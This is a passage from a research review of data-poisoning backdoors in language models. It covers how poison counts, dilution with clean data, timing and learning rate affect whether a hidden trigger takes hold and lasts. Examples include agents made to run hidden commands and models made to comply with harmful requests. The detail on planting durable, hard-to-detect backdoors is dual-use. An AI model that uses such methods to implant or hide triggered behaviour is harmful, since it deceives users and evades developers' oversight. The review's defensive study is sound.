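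The zero at the bottom of the hate-speech curve should be read with some caution. Many of the paper's hate-speech classifiers with an ASR of zero have a clean accuracy of exactly 86.0%. They probably gave every comment the same label, which would mean they had learned neither the task nor the backdoor. The gradual rise on film-review sentences is less affected by this problem, since accuracy there was mostly around 90%.

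Kirci and Gursoy also held the number of poisoned examples fixed and varied which examples carried the trigger, choosing them either at random or because another classifier found them hard to label correctly. When they poisoned 450 film reviews by inserting a trigger sentence, the ASR for BERT, an older and much smaller language model, was 10% with random examples and 62% with hard ones. The average ASR over 48 combinations of model, dataset and attack rose from 42% to 68%. A threshold measured with randomly chosen examples can therefore overestimate how many an attacker would need.

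### Behaviour that the poison shows only indirectly

In some experiments, the poisoned examples don't contain the full behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned models to name birds. The poisoned prompts contained a particular first name and were paired with obsolete 19th-century bird names, while the clean prompts contained other first names and were paired with current bird names. After training, the models often answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, but mostly when the trigger name was in the prompt.

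Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters did this in 77% of its answers after training on 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples. A control run with the same total number of examples and gradient steps, but 100 poisoned examples, reached 7.7%. So this backdoor also has a minimum, or at least a steep rise, between 100 and 600 poisoned examples.

But without the clean examples, the 600 poisoned examples produced a rate of at most 10%. In a related experiment, Clarke and colleagues used 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers, written by a model instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German. Training on them alone produced no German answers, even when the researchers trained for as many steps as in their largest mixture. Adding 100,000 clean lists raised the rate of German answers to 72% on prompts with the trigger.

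The clean examples here use the same task as the poisoned ones but lack the trigger, so they show the model what the trigger changes. They play much the same role as the clean conversations that keep the agent's backdoor conditional, but here the behaviour barely appears without them. A poison count is therefore incomplete without a description of the clean data, especially when the behaviour is indirect.

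### Why the thresholds differ

The next table collects the fine-tuning results, roughly from the lowest count to the highest.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Poison count | ASR at that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, Qwen 2.5 7B | One wrong label | About 6; 15 | 50%; 96% |
| Lelle, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | One wrong label | 19; 23 | 56%; 92% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Compliance with harmful requests | About 19; 32 (fitted curve) | 50%; 80% |
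| *The 'Sure' Trap*, GPT-3.5 Turbo | One word of agreement to harmful requests | 20 to 50 | Rises to nearly 100% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch to German | 50 to 90 | Passes 80% |
| Clarke and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | 19th-century persona | 100; 600 | 8%; 77% |
| Kirci and Gursoy, long film reviews | Wrong label, learned from correctly labelled poison | 225 to 450 | Nearly 100% |
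| Kirci and Gursoy, hate speech | Wrong label, learned from correctly labelled poison | About 770 | 60% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Hidden command | 750 at the lowest; commonly from 1,000 | At least 90% |

The experiments differ in how sharply the backdoor appears, as well as in how many poisoned examples it needs. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the backdoor is absent at 10 examples and reliable at 23, a little more than double. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the same change takes a fivefold increase, from 3 to 15. The agent's backdoor first appears at about 750 examples and still fails with some seeds at 2,000. The hate-speech backdoor is only at 60% after a twentyfold increase. None of these experiments shows a jump from no effect to full effect between neighbouring counts.

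The choice of success criterion explains little of the spread. Moving the cut-off from 50% to 90% raises the threshold from 19 to 23 examples for the smaller Qwen model and roughly doubles it for the larger one. By comparison, in the smaller model, the hidden command takes more than 40 times as many examples as the wrong label. A lower cut-off might shrink that gap somewhat, but the tables in Pallakonda and colleagues list most runs only as successes or failures, so it is unclear where the agent's ASR passes 50%.

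Counting exposures instead of examples narrows the gap further, to a factor of about 15. Lelle's model has about 130 exposures with 23 poisoned examples, and the agent has 2,000 exposures with 1,000 poisoned examples.

Model size can't explain the remainder. If only size mattered, a 4-billion-parameter model should have a threshold between those of the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, which means between 6 and 19 examples.

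One training setting, the LoRA rank, has been tested in a controlled way. With 25 poisoned examples, Lelle measured an average ASR of 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed. Apparently, a smaller add-on can learn the task but have trouble learning the backdoor. But the agent's add-on had rank 64, which should have made the backdoor easier to learn. The learning rate also affects how much poison a model needs, but both experiments used the same peak value. None of the experiments in the table compares LoRA with full fine-tuning while keeping other conditions equal.

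A subtle trigger is a better candidate. When Lelle replaced the technical citation with a longer phrase made mostly of common words, the average ASR at 25 poisoned examples fell from 100% to 79%. Kirci and Gursoy found larger differences. With about 138 randomly chosen film-review sentences and BERT as the classifier, the ASR was 93% for inserted rare words, 76% for an inserted sentence, 36% for a particular sentence structure and 28% for a writing style. The agent's trigger is subtle in another way, since the trigger year may differ by only one digit from the year in a clean conversation. That could well raise the threshold, but nobody has trained the same agent with a more conspicuous trigger to check.

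The most natural explanation is the complexity of the behaviour. The order of the table broadly supports this, as does *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where 250 documents never installed a harmful command but 250 longer documents were enough to install gibberish. However, none of these comparisons isolates complexity, because each also changes the trigger, the training data or the training settings.

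It is also unclear what "complexity" should mean. The agent's hidden command is a single fixed string, which is arguably simpler than answering any question in German. How much of each poisoned example teaches the backdoor may matter more. In Lelle's classifier, the model's whole answer is the poisoned word. In the agent's conversations, the hidden command is one short passage among many that are identical in the clean version, so each example probably pushes the weights less strongly towards the backdoor. Souly and colleagues leave the effect of complexity as an open question. Repeating the agent sweep with the same conversations and trigger, but with a one-word behaviour in place of the command, would test it directly.

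## Is it the number of poisoned examples or their share that matters?

For years, researchers usually described a poisoning attack by the percentage of the training data that was poisoned. That made sense for early attacks, which tried to make a model worse at its whole task. To ruin a spam filter in general, for instance, an attacker has to outweigh the clean examples, which counteract the poisoned ones. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that most earlier work assumed the poison made up a large part of the training data, such as 20%.

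Chen and colleagues instead planted a backdoor in a face-recognition system with about 600,000 clean training images, and they reported the number of poisoned examples. Five poisoned images, about 0.0008% of the data, were enough to make the system misidentify pictures resembling one chosen image. About 50, or 0.008%, were enough to make it misidentify any face combined with a chosen pattern, such as a pair of glasses, with an ASR above 90%.

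### Why dilution looked like a protection

Backdoor researchers continued to report percentages, partly because the count and the share are interchangeable when an experiment uses only one size of dataset. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, mixed 20 to 400 poisoned examples into about 5,000 examples and trained for ten epochs. As few as 100 made the models consistently misjudge the sentiment of text containing a chosen phrase, even in tasks absent from the training data. That amount is 100 examples, 1,000 exposures or 2% of the data. The experiment can't show which of these figures would still apply to a larger dataset, because the amount of clean data hardly changed. Souly and colleagues make the same criticism of several other fine-tuning attacks.

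There is also a theoretical reason to expect the share to matter. Training tries to reduce the average error over the whole dataset. If poison makes up a fraction *p* of the data, that average is

(1 − *p*) × (error on clean data) + *p* × (error on poisoned data).

The formula contains the share of poisoned examples but not their number, so adding clean data should make the poison less important. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the homeopathic-learning experiments, states the expectation that clean data will weaken an attack or at best leave it unchanged.

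But the share matters much less if the model can reduce both errors at once. When the trigger never appears in the clean data, a large enough model can learn the backdoor without making more mistakes on clean examples. According to a comment under *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, clean data counteracts a behaviour that is supposed to appear everywhere, but not one tied to a trigger that the clean data lacks. Clarke and colleagues cite an example of the first kind of behaviour from Simon Schrodi and others, who transferred a hidden bias from one model to another. The transfer almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased model.

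The length of training matters too. If the number of epochs is fixed, adding clean data increases the number of gradient steps, but the model still sees each poisoned example the same number of times, and each one still makes up the same fraction of a batch. Adding clean data reduces the number of exposures only if the number of gradient steps stays fixed.

### Poisoned images among millions of clean ones

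*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) reported one of the first direct tests, four years before the 250-document result. The test used CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and training makes the two lists similar for matching pairs. The poisoned examples were images with a small patch in one corner, paired with captions describing an unrelated object.

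Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned examples at 300 or 75 and varied the size of the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million image-caption pairs. Measuring the attack success rate precisely would have required training 32 models per setting, so for most comparisons they trained eight and measured how much more similar the model's embeddings of two images became when both images had the patch.

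With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor was about equally strong at every dataset size. With 75, it stayed strong up to about a million pairs and weakened at 2 and 3 million. The table also gives the poisoned share at each size and an estimate of how many gradient steps included poison, based on the 30 epochs and batches of 1,024 used in training.

| Poison count | Dataset size | Poison share | Steps with poison | Backdoor |
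|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50,000 | 0.6% | about 1,500 | Strong |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | about 8,600 | Strong |
| 75 | 50,000 | 0.15% | about 1,200 | Strong |
| 75 | 1 million | 0.0075% | about 2,200 | Strong up to about this size |
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | about 2,200 | Weaker |

Carlini and Terzis suggested that once the data contains "enough" poisoned examples, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. If so, the number of poisoned examples would decide the outcome well above that threshold, while their share would still matter near it. Even with 75 poisoned examples among 3 million, the model treated patched images as clearly more alike than ordinary ones, so dilution weakened the backdoor without removing it.

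On their own, however, these results could also be explained by a minimum share of poisoned examples. The backdoor was strong at shares of about 0.0075% and above, and weaker at about 0.004% and below. Testing a very small number of poisoned examples in a small dataset, such as 5 among 50,000, would have separated the two explanations. If the share determines success, those 5 should work as well as 300 among 3 million. The pretraining runs from scratch did include such a comparison, and 100 poisoned documents failed there, while 250 succeeded at a much smaller share.

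The table also shows that going from 50,000 to 3 million pairs spread the 300 poisoned examples over almost six times as many gradient steps. If spreading poison out makes it more effective, that could have offset some of the effect of dilution. With 75 examples, the number of poisoned steps had almost stopped growing by a million pairs, roughly where the backdoor began to weaken. This may be a coincidence. But because the two effects could offset each other, dilution may matter even when the backdoor stays equally strong as the dataset grows.

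### Formulas for the attack success rate

Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples more directly. They resumed the training of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poison mixed in at shares from 0.1% to 5%. After the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate for switching to German was similar across these shares, although the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into each batch.

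Their fitted equations relate ASR to the poison count *β* and the dataset size *n*. They come from symbolic regression, a computer search through combinations of simple operations. The one for the Llama model, as given earlier, is

ASR = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*β*).

Each extra poisoned example multiplies the exponent by the second 0.86, making it 14% smaller. As the exponent approaches zero, *n* raised to that power approaches 1, and ASR approaches its ceiling, the first 0.86.

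To find the count needed for an ASR of 50%, set the formula equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

0.86^*β* = ln(0.86/0.5) / ln *n* = 0.542 / ln *n*.

The right-hand side is 0.0785 for *n* = 1,000 and 0.0471 for *n* = 100,000, which gives the counts of about 17 and 20 mentioned earlier. The required share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%.

This growth is very slow because it follows the logarithm of a logarithm. Squaring the dataset's size, for example from 1,000 to a million, raises the requirement by fewer than five examples. But the dataset still matters at low counts, as the next table shows.

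| Poison count | ASR with 1,000 examples | ASR with 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |

The larger dataset cuts the predicted ASR by almost two thirds at 10 poisoned examples but makes almost no difference at 40. Carlini and Terzis found the same pattern with images.

The formula describes a Gompertz curve, a lopsided S-shape that rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. It can be rewritten as 0.86 · exp(−ln *n* · e^(−0.151*β*)), which changes smoothly at every value of *β*. The formula therefore sets no hard minimum number of poisoned examples. Even one raises the predicted ASR slightly, although the change would be too small to detect in most tests.

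That smoothness is weak evidence against a hard minimum, because the search could combine only addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms, and so could not produce an equation with a sudden jump. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations can produce a different equation. Their selection rules also favoured an equation containing both *n* and *β*, so the presence of *n* is not independent evidence that dataset size matters.

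Rounding causes a more practical problem. The formula for switching GPT-3.5 Turbo to German is

ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*).

As printed, the formula predicts that ASR reaches 80% at about 32 poisoned examples for *n* = 1,000 and 37 for *n* = 100,000. In the experiment, ASR reached 80% at between 50 and 90. The mismatch is probably due to the rounding of 0.9 to one digit. If the unrounded value were 0.94, the predictions would be about 54 and 63. Rounding matters less in the Llama formula, where rounding the second 0.86 shifts the halfway point by less than one example.

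The Pythia formula, (4.7 · 10⁻³)^(0.37^*β*), does not include *n*. Here *β* presumably stands for batches. If it meant single examples, two would give an ASR of almost 50%, which can't be right. The formula gives 90% at *β* = 4, which fits one of the Pythia experiments, where ASR became high after four batches made up entirely of poison. In that experiment, the amount of clean data was the amount the model had seen before the poison, which varied about fourfold.

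### When clean data strengthens the backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found cases where clean data helps the attack, whereas the experiments above measured how much it harms the attack. They call this homeopathic learning, after the claim in homeopathy that dilution makes a remedy stronger. In the number-list experiment described earlier, 5,000 poisoned lists did not teach a model to answer in German until the researchers added clean lists.

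They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share. With no poison, the model never answered in German. With 30% poison, it did so on 59% of prompts containing the trigger. With 100% poison, the rate was zero again. Increasing the poison count from 9,000 to 30,000 removed the backdoor because it left no clean lists. In a second set of runs, the rate also rose and then fell, but the peak was lower and came at 35% poison, so its exact position is uncertain.

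The kind of clean data matters as much as the amount. In another comparison, the researchers mixed 10,000 poisoned lists with 20,000 other examples. When the others were clean number lists, the model answered in German 34% of the time. When they were general instructions and answers, it never did. The poison count, share, exposures and number of gradient steps were the same in both cases, so none of them can explain the difference.

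The effect also occurs in image classifiers. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all mislabelled as 7. When they added the patch to images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had no poisoned examples in training, the network classified 10% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised that rate to 61%, while adding the same number of images of the other digits lowered it to 6%.

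On the digits 0 to 4, however, the patch almost always produced a 7 with or without the extra clean images. The clean data made the backdoor spread to new digits. In the number-list experiment, the model likewise had to show a behaviour that no training example contained. Clean data may therefore matter much more when a backdoor has to generalise beyond its examples than when the examples show the behaviour directly, as they do for gibberish output.

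### More clean data, more gradient steps

Homeopathic learning may occur simply because the model needed more gradient steps to learn German. Most of these experiments fixed the number of epochs, so adding clean data also made training longer. Ten epochs on 5,000 lists in batches of 128 take about 390 steps. With 100,000 clean lists added, they take about 8,200.

The control run described earlier counts against this. It used the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and trained for as many steps as the largest mixture. Clarke and colleagues also tried 100,000 different poisoned lists with nearly as many steps, and the rate never exceeded 4%. So more steps alone are not enough. But these controls cover only the two ends of the curve, so longer training could still account for part of the rise in between.

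The control without clean data has the same number of steps as the mixture, but it also gives the model about 21 times as many exposures to poison, because every batch consists entirely of poison. The comparison with general instructions avoids this problem because both mixtures had the same share of poison in each batch. The digit experiment avoids it too, since every run there had the same number of steps.

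Longer training remains a serious confound in experiments without such controls, including the sweep of agent backdoors by Pallakonda and colleagues. If extra training steps strengthen a backdoor while dilution weakens it, the two effects can cancel, making it look as though only the number of poisoned examples matters.

### A regression model of the effect

To explain why clean examples help, Clarke and colleagues use ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to data while penalising large coefficients. In their model, each example has two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (a name). The regression estimates how much of the unwanted trait each feature accounts for.

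Every poisoned example has both the task feature and the trigger feature, so poisoned examples alone can't show which one matters. If the trait has strength 1, the data fit equally well whether the task accounts for all of it, the trigger does, or they share it. The penalty determines the split. The trigger is a name, which is a small part of the prompt, so in the model its feature is assumed to be much weaker than the task's and needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect. Minimising the penalty therefore assigns nearly all of the trait to the task.

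The test prompts are ordinary questions that include the trigger but not the task. They reveal only the part of the trait assigned to the trigger, which is almost nothing. In this account, the training has an effect, but most of it doesn't show up in the test because the prompts leave out the task.

Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait. They are evidence that the task doesn't cause the trait, so the fit has to assign more of it to the trigger. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, the fraction of the trait assigned to the trigger is

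*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀)).

Here *a* and *c* are the strengths of the penalty on using the task and the trigger, respectively, and *a* is much smaller than *c*. Both are measured in number of examples. The quantity *q* measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind of prompt.

For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the last term in the denominator from 30 to 0.015 and raises *L* to 76%. Adding unrelated data, with *q* = 0, leaves *L* at about 3%.

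The formula also means that *L* can't exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), however much clean data there is. That limit is 25% with 500 poisoned examples and about 6% with 100. If the behaviour appears only when *L* passes some level, a backdoor therefore still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, even though *L* itself rises smoothly.

Suppose that level is 50%. With the same constants and *q* = 1, reaching it takes about 2,950 poisoned examples when there are 3,000 clean ones, 1,760 when there are 10,000, and 1,520 when there are 100,000. With 1,450 clean examples or fewer, no amount of poison is enough. In this model, the threshold depends on both the poison and the clean data. But once there is plenty of contrasting clean data, the required count barely changes, so it could look like a constant.

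This helps reconcile homeopathic learning with the Llama results. When Souly and colleagues added clean data, they added ordinary instructions and kept the number of contrasting refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. Their nearly flat curves therefore show that unrelated clean data has little effect, but not what would happen if the contrasting refusals were removed or multiplied.

The regression model has clear failures, and Clarke and colleagues treat it as a simplified hypothesis. It wrongly predicts that poison alone will never work, however much there is. Gemma 3 began to answer in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists without clean data, and two runs with 200,000 reached 100%. The same model needed only a few thousand poisoned lists when they were mixed with clean ones.

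The model also has no batches, so it can't explain why too much clean data sometimes weakens the backdoor again. With 100,000 clean lists, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never answered in German after training on 400 poisoned lists, but it sometimes did after 500. With 500 poisoned lists, the best rates of German answers in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but only 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the best rates were between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 lists.

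Dilution again seems to matter near the threshold but not well above it. But the results with 500 poisoned lists are noisy. Three sets of runs with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists had average best rates of 21%, 10% and 3%, so two runs per setting are too few to measure how quickly the backdoor weakens. Clarke and colleagues suggest that what matters may be the average number of poisoned examples in a batch, since the decline began at around one per batch.

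## Does the threshold depend on when in training the poison appears?

In most experiments so far, poisoned examples appeared at random points throughout training. The same examples could instead appear together, either near the start or in the last few steps, when the model has already learned a lot and the learning rate is usually lower.

Timing can affect two thresholds. One is the number of poisoned examples needed to form a backdoor, measured right after the last poisoned example. The other is the number needed for the backdoor to last until training ends. The two are nearly equal when the poison is spread evenly through training, because the last of 250 randomly placed documents arrives, on average, 99.6% of the way through. They can differ widely when all the poison comes early.

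### Three starting points in one pretraining run

To test the effect of timing, Souly and colleagues took published Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000-step pretraining run and trained each on ten batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. In each example, the trigger appeared at a random point in an English text, and the next 300 tokens were in German.

All three models received the same poison, but the last had already seen about four times as much clean data as the first. The researchers used the same learning rate for all three to keep it from affecting the comparison. They chose the very low rate that the original run had reached by step 142,000. ASR was high after about four batches at every checkpoint. When they repeated the test with the rate each checkpoint had in the original run, ASR was again high after roughly four batches, though the results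 were noisier at step 35,000, where the rate was higher.

So the amount of earlier clean training had no visible effect on forming this backdoor. However, the test is coarse because each batch adds 1,024 poisoned examples. The fitted Pythia equation gives an ASR of 14% after one batch and 76% after three. One checkpoint could need several hundred more poisoned examples than another, and the two could easily look the same.

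Poisoning in full batches also made the backdoor a little less precise. The models still continued ordinary English text in English, but they sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. A short period of clean training corrected most of these errors. Souly and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker whose poison comes early, because the clean training that follows makes the backdoor harder to detect.

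### Examples or gradient steps?

Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned examples, about 16 times as many as the 250 documents that installed the gibberish backdoor. The comparison is loose because switching to German is a different behaviour from writing gibberish, and the Pythia models started from partly trained checkpoints at a very low learning rate. But another set of Pythia runs kept the behaviour the same and varied how concentrated the poisoned examples were.

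In those runs, Souly and colleagues resumed training from step 71,000 and varied two settings separately. Density was the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%), and frequency was how often a poisoned batch came up (every step, every second step or every fifth step). At a given density, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned examples whatever the frequency. At a higher density, the model needed more poisoned examples but slightly fewer steps.

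A batch with 10% poison contains about 102 poisoned examples, and one with 50% contains 512. If only the number of examples mattered, a model trained on the 50% batches should need a fifth as many poisoned steps, whereas if only the number of steps mattered, it should need just as many. The reported result, "slightly fewer" steps, is much closer to the second prediction. Souly and colleagues therefore suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data, and they leave the idea for others to test. The steps evidently don't have to be consecutive, since four clean steps between poisoned ones did little to weaken the attack.

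The number of poisoned steps doesn't fully determine whether a model learns the backdoor either. Four steps were enough when every example in the batch was poisoned, while 100 documents spread over as many as 100 steps failed to install the gibberish backdoor. Even allowing for the different behaviours, a model probably learns much less from a step with one poisoned document among hundreds of clean ones than from a step in which every example is poisoned. The simplest explanation for both results is diminishing returns, where the first few poisoned examples in a batch add a lot and the five-hundredth adds almost nothing. Nobody has measured the low end of that curve directly, and even the lowest density in these packing tests put about a hundred poisoned examples in each poisoned batch.

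The distinction matters little for poison scattered through a large pretraining dataset, because almost every poisoned batch would contain a single poisoned document. But poisoned batches would be much further apart than in the frequency experiment. In a run as long as Pythia's, 250 documents would be about 570 steps apart on average, so the five-step spacing that Souly and colleagues tested provides little evidence about forgetting between documents.

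### Poison at the start or end of fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples at a constant learning rate. They compared spreading the poisoned examples evenly with putting them in one block at the start or the end. The block also contained the matching refusals, and the rest of the data was ordinary instructions.

Spreading the poisoned examples evenly through training worked best. Putting them in one block at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 of them. A block at the start was mostly ineffective by the end of training, because the ordinary examples that followed had largely removed the backdoor.

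With 20 poisoned examples, however, placing them at the start of training left a backdoor that was still detectable when training finished, while placing them at the end produced none. This is odd because no later training could undo poison placed at the end. The surviving backdoor was presumably weak, since early blocks generally did poorly, but the result still needs an explanation.

Both arrangements use the same data, so the explanation must involve the order. Souly and colleagues infer that ordinary fine-tuning made the backdoor harder to learn but did not completely remove one already learned. They call this path dependence. As evidence, they found that when the poisoned examples came in a block at the end, fewer were needed after about 1,000 ordinary examples than after about 10,000. They say they have no good explanation for why harmless instructions would have this effect.

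The number of gradient steps may partly explain why even spacing works better than a block at the end. A block of 20 poisoned examples and 20 refusals fills one and a quarter batches of 32, so the model trains on it for about two steps. Spread over 10,000 examples, the same 20 poisoned examples would fall in 19 or 20 separate steps. This explanation also fits the density experiment, but it can't explain why a block at the start works better than one at the end, since both get the same number of steps.

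Momentum might explain why a poisoned block at the end of training is less effective than one at the start. Most optimisers (the rules that turn errors into weight changes) carry part of each update over into the following steps. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that after a model trained on a passage of invented facts, the probability it gave those facts kept rising for several steps. If the Llama runs used momentum, training stopped before the last two batches had their full effect, whereas a block at the start had time to take full effect. Adding a few dozen clean steps after the final block would test this. But momentum wouldn't explain why the final block is more effective after a shorter period of ordinary fine-tuning, so some path dependence may remain.

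### Learning rate

The learning rate has a larger and clearer effect than position. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets users scale its undisclosed base rate by a multiplier. Souly and colleagues used multipliers from 1 to 16 to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. They used 1,000 examples in total and raised the poison count in steps of ten. Passing 80% ASR took 20 poisoned examples at a multiplier of 16 and 90 at a multiplier of 1. The Llama experiments showed the same trend.

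The number of poisoned examples required rose 4.5-fold when the learning rate fell 16-fold, so it grew roughly as the square root of the reduction. If halving the learning rate had halved what the model learned from each example, the lowest rate would have required 320 poisoned examples. The square root is a rough estimate from the two ends of the range, but they are enough to show that the poison count multiplied by the learning rate isn't constant. Thresholds from different papers therefore aren't comparable unless the learning rates are.

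Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) studied how well Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 learned new facts at nine learning rates. Uptake improved up to a rate of 0.00003 and then dropped sharply at 0.0003, the highest tested, possibly because such large updates destabilised the model.

Developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, which changes the effect of late poison. When Souly and colleagues lowered the rate linearly during the Llama runs, evenly spread poison worked about as well as before, but a block at the end became ineffective. This is unsurprising because the learning rate is so low by then. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, a block with 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals takes up the last 2% of training. If the rate falls to zero, it averages only about 1% of its starting value there.

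Developers face the same trade-off with specialised data that they save for late in training. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) analyses it in a simplified mathematical model. Putting all the specialised data at the end is best when the learning rate is constant, but may not be when the rate decays strongly enough, because training can then no longer change the model much by the time the data appears. In the paper's experiments with language models, the best schedules began to lower the learning rate only after the specialised data had entered training.

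### Forming a backdoor and keeping it

Poison that arrives early, by contrast, benefits from a high learning rate, but a long stretch of clean training follows and can weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained the Pythia checkpoint from step 142,000 on five fully poisoned batches, then on clean data for the rest of the original schedule, about 1,000 steps. ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, ASR drops about as much over the first ten steps as over the next 90, and about as much again over the next 900.

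The density and frequency of the poison also affected how long the backdoor lasted. Souly and colleagues took three Pythia models poisoned at different densities and frequencies, all with an ASR near 100%, and trained them on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. ASR declined at different speeds, and one model that fell faster than another at first had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's ASR when poisoning stops is therefore not enough to predict how long it will last. With only three cases, the researchers don't try to say which combination makes a backdoor last longest.

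In the Llama runs, when a block of poison at the start was followed by 100,000 clean examples (about 3,100 steps at the stated batch size), the ASR ended near zero for every number of poisoned examples tested. Making the backdoor last through that much clean training would therefore take more poisoned examples than any run used, although far fewer were enough to form it.

Training against the behaviour itself works much faster. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5 models, backdoored with 90 and 180 poisoned examples, and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero, with or without ordinary instruction training first. None of the examples needed to contain the trigger. But developers can use this method only against behaviours they already expect, such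 as compliance with harmful requests.

Clean training doesn't always weaken a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) finds that later reinforcement learning without poison can strengthen backdoors planted in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues cite work by Evan Hubinger and others in which backdoors survived standard later training, especially in larger models.

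Experiments with facts separate the two stages more clearly. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted text at different phases of pretraining in six 1-billion-parameter models. The models could forget text they had seen only in an early phase. Retention also depends on how varied the examples are. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, one after another. After the twentieth, the model correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the earlier facts if it had learned each from varied examples, but 2.9% if it had learned them from repeated statements. A backdoor taught with many different poisoned examples might likewise outlast one taught with copies of a few, even with the same number of exposures.

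Chang and colleagues measured how quickly facts fade in pretraining. They inserted passages about invented people and events into the training data of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and showed some of the passages ten times at intervals of 100 steps. After the last exposure, the gain in the facts' log-probability shrank along a logarithmic curve like the one for the Pythia backdoor. The model lost about a quarter of the gain each time the number of steps since the last exposure grew tenfold. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that the gain would disappear after roughly 100 billion tokens.

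In the 13-billion-parameter gibberish runs, the 250 poisoned documents were about a billion tokens apart. As a rough estimate, if the backdoor faded like OLMo's facts, the model would still have about half of the gain from one document when it reached the next. In the 600-million-parameter runs, the documents were about 50 million tokens apart, and the model would still have about four fifths.

By that reasoning, the larger models should have needed more documents, but they didn't. They may make up for the extra forgetting by learning more from each exposure. Chang and colleagues found a larger immediate gain in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 1-billion-parameter version. But this explanation is only a plausible guess, because it applies a forgetting curve for facts in one model to backdoors in models of different sizes.

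### Do late checkpoints learn less readily?

The Pythia experiment suggests that the stage of pretraining doesn't affect how easily a backdoor forms. However, Pythia's training was short by current standards, at about 300 billion tokens (143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long). Open models such as OLMo were trained on several trillion tokens, and experiments with their checkpoints can test whether the result holds later in training.

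Chang and colleagues inserted their invented facts at three stages of OLMo's training, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The immediate gain from an exposure was no greater at the later stages, even when they trained all three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate. The 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint forgot repeated passages more slowly at its original learning rate, but only because that rate was lower; the advantage disappeared at the common rate.

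In a second experiment with OLMo, late checkpoints learned new facts less well than earlier ones. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) took checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model and trained each on about 210 million more tokens, mostly from biomedical abstracts. Mixed in were passages about invented facts, some shown once and others in ten paraphrased versions. The table gives the percentage improvement in the model's log-probability score for these facts by the end of the extra training.

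| Learning rate | Step 118,000 | Step 369,000 | Step 554,000 | Step 738,000 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| 0.0004 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| 0.001 | 17.3 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 5.0 |

At a learning rate of 0.0004, which Kim and colleagues used for their main results, the final checkpoint learned about a quarter less than the earliest. The decline was much steeper at 0.001, and at 0.0001 the stage of pretraining made almost no difference. Each comparison holds the learning rate fixed, so the decline at higher rates is an effect of the pretraining stage, but the size of that effect depends on the learning rate.

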